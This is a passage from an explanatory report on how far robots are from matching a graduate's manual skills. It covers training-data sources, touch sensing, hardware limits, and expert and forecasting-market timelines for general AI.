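Simulation is the cheapest source of training data, and it works well for walking. According to Understanding AI, the robotics company Skild trained a four-legged robot in simulation for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and the robot kept walking after engineers sawed its legs in half.

Handling objects is harder to simulate, and Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, generated 5,704 hours of simulated work in 94,200 settings, and a real robot trained on them could put an apple on a plate. The researchers did not try tight insertions, cloth, liquids or powders, which make up most of what a chemistry student handles.

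The evidence for human video is stronger. *HumanScale* (2026) found that an hour of human video could be more useful in pretraining than an hour of robot data, probably because people film in more varied places. In *EgoScale* (2026), error fell along an almost perfect line as the amount of video grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and performance on real robots improved as error fell.

Human video may need to be combined with robot data, though. *UniWAM* (2026) reports that mixing in human video made a robot perform worse when both datasets were small. Physical Intelligence found that its models learned from human video only after pretraining on varied robot data. Ma and colleagues added 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data, roughly quadrupling the total. In tests on real robots, success across 20 tasks without task-specific training rose from 20.0 to 30.5 per cent.

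Goldberg's remedy is to use conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to sell, then use data recorded on the job to improve them. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has collected 22 years' worth of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Its robots drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in when that happens.

A large fleet could collect data quickly. If the 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026 each did eight hours of varied work a day, they would record 100,000 years of data in about eight years. But most of them greet visitors or perform. Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem because robots must be useful before anyone will give them the work that would make them more useful.

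Better methods can replace some of the data. Datasets describe hand movements differently; the vertical axis may point up in one and down in another. When Ma and colleagues converted 1,000 hours of data from four sources to one convention, success in the randomised test rose from 18.0 to 26.4 per cent. Their scaling line for a similar model suggests that collecting six or seven times more video would give about the same improvement. *Teach and Grow* (2026) says existing scaling laws mostly leave out what a robot could learn after deployment.

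It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a blog post, combines several remedies. It starts from 70,000 years for a single robot and divides by 1,000 robots, by 10 for simulation and by 10 for human video:

70,000 / (1,000 × 10 × 10) = 0.7 years

The post puts the cost at about a billion dollars. Its main weakness, as its author admits, is the assumption that the savings multiply. If simulation and video teach the same things, a factor of ten is lost and the estimate becomes seven years. The target is also only 2 trillion tokens, a tenth of what 100,000 years of reading implies. Even so, the post shows that closing the gap depends as much on money and organisation as on time, provided that the recordings contain what a robot needs to learn.

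### Whether video leaves out too much

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in his September 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that the money going into training humanoids will not make them dexterous. People depend on touch when they handle things, and video doesn't record it. Fortune (2025) cites his figure of 17,000 nerve endings in each human hand that respond to light touch.

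If Brooks is right, a robot trained on more video could learn which movements to make without learning how much force to use.

Experiments since then strongly support him on the value of touch. In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026), a system completed an insertion task 99 per cent of the time with touch sensors and 31 per cent without them. Without touch, it kept making nearly the same attempt, whereas with touch it tried other angles when it met resistance.

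*Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar difference on five tasks with a real robot. The full system succeeded 70 per cent of the time. Success fell to 42 per cent when the researchers stopped training the system to predict upcoming touch readings, and to 26 per cent when they also removed the touch readings themselves. Each task had only ten trials, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

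The same study weakens his conclusion, because it shows that people can record touch as well as video. The researchers kept 150 robot demonstrations per task and added human demonstrations that included touch. On flipping a page, screwing in a light bulb and toggling a switch, average success rose from 0 to 84 per cent as the human demonstrations increased to 1,000. A year earlier Goldberg had named changing a light bulb as something no robot could do. (Human data alone gave 0 per cent, so the robot demonstrations were essential too.)

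Recordings of touch may not have to be very large. The robot in *SimpleTouch* (2026) had no general training in touch, yet it succeeded in 71.3 per cent of trials on four real tasks, compared with 62.5 per cent for a rival that had that training.

A robot may need touch sensors only while it is learning. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) trained one policy with touch and used it to teach another that had only cameras. The second policy succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time on four real tasks, compared with 50 per cent for a camera-only policy trained without that teacher. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) found that touch could replace a camera on the wrist, which suggests that touch and a close view of the fingers give some of the same information.

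Plain vision also achieves more than Brooks's argument implies. Xiaomi's model receives images, an instruction and the robot's own position. Pretraining raised its success at putting away shoes from 0 to 75 per cent, and a larger version reached 92 per cent. Brooks therefore looks too pessimistic about ordinary tidying, but right about tight fits, slippery objects and anything a hand hides from view, all of which are common in practical courses.

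### Hands, batteries, computers and price

Even with better training data, a robot would still need a capable hand. Figure's fingertip sensors detect about 3 grams, while a healthy human fingertip can usually feel a nylon thread pressing with 0.07 grams, roughly forty times less. Training data can also simplify the hand too much. Some datasets in Open-HumanWAM track 21 points on each hand, but the model learns only the wrist's position and angle and a single number for how far the hand is open. That suits a two-fingered gripper but would not teach a robot to roll a test tube between its fingers.

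Hands and wrists also wear out. Sacra, an investment research firm, says that Figure redesigned the electronics in its robot's forearms and wrists after problems at the BMW plant. The robots there worked for 1,250 hours in total. A three-year degree takes 3,600 hours, at 40 hours a week for 30 weeks a year, and a student's hands can heal during that time. Manufacturers rarely publish how long a robot hand lasts under daily use, so it is hard to say how often a robot would miss class for repairs.

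Battery life is a smaller problem. Figure said in 2025 that its Figure 03 robot has a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery and runs for about five hours, an average of 460 watts. A person who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day uses an average of about 116 watts. Five hours is long enough for a laboratory class, and the robot could recharge over lunch. It could not work a nurse's twelve-hour shift without several breaks or a second battery.

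Onboard computers can already run a fast policy. Figure ran its 2025 Helix, including a planner with 7 billion parameters, on chips inside the robot. Much larger planners run into a limit on memory speed. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a robot computer released in 2025, has 128 gigabytes of memory and can read about 273 gigabytes a second. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit. But if the computer had to read all of them for every token, it would take

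100 / 273 ≈ 0.37 seconds

per token, and a thousand tokens of reasoning would take six minutes. Models that use only some of their parameters at a time are faster. For now, the most capable planners run in data centres, so the robot depends on a network connection as well as on the planner's own speed. Thor uses up to 130 watts, and a human brain about 20.

Robots have become cheap enough for a university to buy. The company 1X began taking orders for its NEO home robot at $20,000 in October 2025. That is about $5.60 an hour over the 3,600 hours of a degree, before repairs and human help. Brooks doubts that prices will fall the way they did for computer chips, because a robot has to move real loads. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that today's machines are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, which might allow a fourfold fall in price. The Chinese company Unitree was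 selling a small humanoid for about $5,900 in 2025, but the basic model had no working fingers, so it would be of little use at a laboratory bench.

The table compares what a robot student would need with the best measures so far. Some of the needs, especially for data, are rough guesses.

| What is needed | Best current measure | How far it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: 100,000 years, if robots need as much as language models | 57 years used for GEN-1; Index takes in 5.75 years a day | About 1,750 times GEN-1's total, or 48 years of Index uploads |
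| New tasks without task-specific training, about as reliably as a graduate | 30.5% across 20 real tasks in Open-HumanWAM | Fails more than two-thirds of the time |
| Tight fits with many different tools | 99% on one insertion task, with touch | Nobody has shown it across a whole practical course |
| Fingertips that feel 0.07 grams | About 3 grams | Roughly 40 times less sensitive |
| Hands that last 3,600 hours | 1,250 hours at BMW, shared by two robots | At most about a third of the time demonstrated |
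| Power for an eight-hour day | About five hours | One recharge |
| A strong planner that responds within seconds | A 7-billion-parameter planner on board; stronger ones in data centres | The strongest can take minutes and need a network |
| A price a university could pay | $20,000 for a home humanoid | Little or nothing, before repairs and human help |

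## Forecasts by experts and forecasting markets

Thousands of people have published forecasts of when machines will match humans, but most don't cover physical skills. The main exception is a question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers submit probabilities for future events. They don't bet money, so the site is not strictly a market. It combines their forecasts into a running median and scores each person once the answer is known.

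### A question that includes a robot

In the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Barnett (2020) asks when a single system will meet four conditions. Manifold, a play-money betting site, has a copy of the question with the same title and conditions.

| Condition | What the system must do | Do existing systems meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass as human for two hours, exchanging text, images and audio with judges who are trying to expose it | Unclear |
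| Exam questions | Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU and 90% on average | Yes on the average, doubtful on every subject |
| Programming | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of coding exercises, at the first attempt | Probably |
| Robot | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people | No |

The exam condition is harder to meet than it looks, because many of MMLU's virology questions have wrong answers in the official key. A model that knew the subject well could score below 75 per cent on that section. The Turing test condition depends on somebody organising a test, and a machine could fail by outperforming people. For example, a judge who asked for a sonnet, a proof and a translation from Finnish in the same minute would soon identify the machine, because a person would be unlikely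 to manage all three.

The model car is more than half a metre long and has many small parts that must fit together. In recent experiments, general robots failed every time they tried to insert a plug or attach a camera to a tripod, so this condition is clearly unmet.

The four abilities must also belong to one system, rather than to four separate programs with a switch between them. For example, the system must be able to explain its exam answers or name the parts of the car as it works.

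Hardly any graduate could score 75 per cent in all 57 MMLU subjects, so the question sets a higher bar than a degree in that respect. The car-building task is much less demanding than a degree because the robot has to succeed only once. If the job takes 300 steps and the robot gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, with no ability to repair mistakes, it would finish about one car in twenty. A laboratory with enough kits could film the one that worked. A confident, credible statement from the developers would also settle the question without a public demonstration.

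### How the date has moved

In late 2026, the median forecast among about 1,900 forecasters was 15 April 2030. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the estimate fell from 50 years away to five in the four years to early 2025. The forecast date then moved later for a time before moving back.

Anthony (2020) wrote an easier version of the question for Metaculus, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which does not require a robot. The system must pass a shorter and easier Turing test, interpret ambiguous pronouns in a set of sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college admissions test), and explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. Metaculus (2023) describes these as things a typical college-educated person could easily do.

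| When | Median without a robot | Median with a robot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Not available | April 2030 | – |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 | 6 years 2 months |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| About March 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 | 4 years 4 months |
| Late 2026 | Not available | April 2030 | – |

Part of the gap comes from the harder Turing test and the coding condition, not from the extra time a body will take. The easier question also has some awkward rules that have little to do with ability, such as a requirement that the system has seen fewer than ten SAT papers in training. That is hard to check for a model trained on much of the internet. If rules like this delay the forecast for the easier question, the true delay for robots is longer than the gap suggests.

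The gap shows that the forecasters expected the robot body to come later. It shrank by nearly two years in about five months, partly because the forecast date for the question without a robot moved later and partly because the date for the harder question, which requires one, moved earlier.

The forecasts vary widely. In late October 2025, the middle half ran from October 2028 to June 2045, with a quarter of the probability after that. The expected date on Manifold is in 2036, but that comes from only 23 traders. It is also an average, so a few bets on the 2080s make it later than the median would be.

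Two smaller Metaculus questions are about robots alone. In mid-2026, 112 forecasters gave a 74 per cent chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would be available for less than $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* had a median forecast of 13 August 2030, from 19 forecasters.

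The second date fits badly with the forecast for the main question. Building a computer is similar to building the model car, and the main question also requires three other abilities, yet the main question's median is four months earlier. The difference may come from the word "commercially", since a laboratory can demonstrate a skill years before anyone sells it. Many people who forecast the date of general AI may also think mostly about software and little about the car.

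### All tasks and all jobs

Surveys reach people who do not use forecasting websites. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those contacted. The survey ran in October 2023, so it does not capture later changes in opinion.

The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. AI Impacts, the group that runs these surveys, puts the 90 per cent date at 2186.

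Other respondents were asked about jobs instead of tasks. They estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their 50 per cent date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks.

This makes little sense if people take both questions literally, because a job consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every job. Both questions were also about what would be possible, not whether employers would adopt it. Researchers may have pictured a list of separate exercises when they read "every task", and a surgeon's or electrician's whole working day when they read "every occupation". If so, the later date may better reflect how hard they think dependable work is, though it is just as reasonable to conclude that neither date means much.

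AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also covers 39 narrower milestones. Two of them are folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee, and assembling any LEGO set from its instructions with general-purpose robot hardware, a task similar to assembling the model car. Researchers thought each was more likely than not to be achieved within ten years, but they expected wiring a new house to take longer.

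Robotics experts were only slightly more pessimistic than AI experts about when machines would reach human level, at least before the recent AI boom. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh surveyed 101 robotics experts and 200 AI experts, and AI Impacts includes the results in its table of past surveys. The median date for a 90 per cent chance of human-level machines was 2118 among robotics experts, 2109 among AI experts and 2060 among non-experts.

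### The newest panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same large panel repeatedly since June 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that participants spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and together wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in the first three.

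Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The panel gave these forecasts in April and May 2026, using a definition of AGI that required no physical skills. The system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

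These dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 per cent likely. The overall probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. It would reach 50 per cent around 2057.

The experts' date for AI without a robot body is therefore about 20 years later than Metaculus's date for AI with one. Much of this gap must come from the definitions. The experts' definition requires near-expert performance in every office job in the economy, while Metaculus's requires passing exams, completing coding exercises, holding a long conversation and assembling one model car, and an ordinary graduate would meet neither. The forecasters also differ, since anyone can join Metaculus, and those who do may be more excited about AI than the panel's economists.

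The panel's questions about physical machines have been narrower or harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20 per cent of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from well under 1 per cent in 2024.

One question offered three scenarios for 2030, and even the "slow progress" scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objects that this is an extremely aggressive minimum, because anyone who expected no such robots by 2030 had no scenario to choose.

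The question's wording also led to a reporting error. The institute first reported that experts gave the "rapid progress" scenario a 23 per cent probability, but the survey had asked what share of the panel would pick that scenario in 2030 as the best match for events. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that these are different. Someone could be certain that rapid progress would not happen and still expect 23 per cent of the panel to say that it had. The institute corrected its report.

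### Will AI researchers speed up robotics?

Optimists about robots often accept that progress has been slow, but expect it to speed up once AI systems do most of the research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make this argument for technology in general. Once software can do the work of an expert AI researcher, developers can run many copies of it, so the world might begin with the equivalent of a hundred thousand extra researchers. These would improve AI and then turn to other technologies. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a century of technological progress could follow in a few years.

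Their best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, which would have taken millions of researcher-years to determine in the laboratory.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives one of the earliest dates. In a November 2026 update, it said such an explosion now looked likely in 2027. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, superhuman systems go on to design robots and organise their mass production.

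In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Researchers in general had been far more doubtful in the 2023 survey, where the median respondent gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

Even if the employees are right, robotics may speed up much less than software. Suppose a robotics project spends 40 per cent of its time on design, programming and analysis, and 60 per cent on building hardware, collecting data and running trials. (The shares are invented, but most roboticists would recognise the problem.) If AI does the desk work ten times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of

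1 / (0.04 + 0.60) ≈ 1.6

Even with infinitely fast desk work, the project would run only 1.7 times as fast. To speed it up further, AI researchers would have to reduce the physical work as well. If better simulation or cleverer experiments also halved the time spent on trials and building, the project would run about 2.9 times as fast.

So the argument depends on how much physical trial and error a good enough researcher can avoid. AlphaFold is encouraging, but it learned from a large public archive of protein structures that people had spent decades measuring, and robotics has no comparable archive yet.

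### Reasons to expect a long delay

Rodney Brooks is the best-known advocate of the view that robots will lag far behind software. Besides his argument about touch, he stresses that satisfying a few dozen early customers is far easier than making a technology work in large numbers. He predicts that the robots people can buy will still have poor dexterity compared with human hands after 2036. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots, expects a general-purpose household humanoid to take about another decade, according to a quotation in the discussion of the panel's wording error.

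Building the robots may cause a further delay. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up*, imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work. Demand would be almost unlimited, but companies can't copy robots like software. They need motors, gears and assembly plants.

Rivière makes the same point in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, noting that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a lot of robots. Companies shipped about 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly 50,000 a year. If each robot replaced one worker, supplying 7 million would take 140 years at that rate, or a little over seven years if production doubled every year.

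This is a strong argument about the labour market, but it is weak on whether a robot could match people across college-level skills, because a single robot would be enough to show that a machine can match a graduate, and its developers could build that robot by hand.

Yann LeCun has a more fundamental objection. He thinks current language models are the wrong basis for human-level AI. In his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that getting the necessary methods to work together would take at least a decade and probably much longer, which puts human-level AI in 2034 at the earliest. He is developing an alternative based on world models and is not pessimistic about machines in general. If world models improve robots quickly, he could be right about the method but human-level AI could arrive sooner than he expects.

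### How past forecasts turned out

AI Impacts first ran its survey in 2016, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the surveys' milestone forecasts with what happened. The median forecast in 2016 was that robots would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, which was too early. In 2026, Figure's robot still failed more than a third of its towel trials, and DYNA's more dependable robots work at only about 60 per cent of a person's speed.

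The same survey's forecast for mathematics was far too late. Researchers expected machines to prove theorems fit for the top journals around 2059. Forecasts had barely changed by December 2024, when AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

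The 2016 researchers expected machines to be able to fold laundry 37 years before they could do research mathematics, but machines could do the mathematics first.

Skilled forecasters underestimated how soon AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected it in 2035 and specialists expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) reports this result among several others. The Todai Robot Project, by contrast, was slightly too optimistic about exams. It aimed to pass the University of Tokyo's exam in 2021, and a general language model passed it in 2025.

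Todd found the same pattern in more recent forecasts. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the score had reached 94 per cent by September. He says superforecasters underestimated progress the most and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to show the opposite. Of the five public predictions it had settled by September 2026, only one came true. The other four, including Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, were too early. But the site collects the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest. It also grades claims about jobs and society, which have changed more slowly than AI's test scores.

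Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue. Most of them followed the field closely, and fewer unexpected things can happen in a year than over a longer period.

Sceptics have made mistakes too. Gary Marcus called a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, "pure fantasy", but recent progress in mathematics has been close to what Schmidt predicted.

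### What a forecast adds

A forecast is an opinion about evidence that is mostly public. A reader who already knows about Figure's 30 homes doesn't necessarily learn anything new when Metaculus forecasters move their date forward, because they may have moved it in response to the same news.

Large numbers of forecasters give less protection than they appear to, since they read the same news and can see one another's median. The formula for trials in the same home applies here as well. If the errors of 1,900 forecasters had a correlation of only 0.1, their average would be about as informative as that of ten independent people:

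1,900 / (1 + 1,899 × 0.1) ≈ 10

The wording of a question can also change forecasts more than any new robot has. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects and the selection of optimistic respondents among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. The 69-year gap between the forecasts for all tasks and for all jobs is an extreme example of a framing effect. The review also reports wide disagreement among experts. In 2025, a quarter of them gave at least an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave at most 30 per cent.

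Forecasts are most useful when the same people have answered similar questions before and someone has checked the results. That record now exists for exams, coding and mathematics, and it suggests moving most experts' dates earlier. Few forecasting questions about robots have been settled, and in the clearest case, on laundry, the predicted date was too early. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the correction for mathematics to robots' manual skills.

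A better test would use short-term questions about robots, such as whether Figure's success rate in unfamiliar homes will pass 90 per cent by the end of 2027, or whether any robot will complete a practical exam alongside students by 2028. Settling a few dozen such questions every year would soon show which forecasters understand robots and whether to take the April 2030 forecast seriously.
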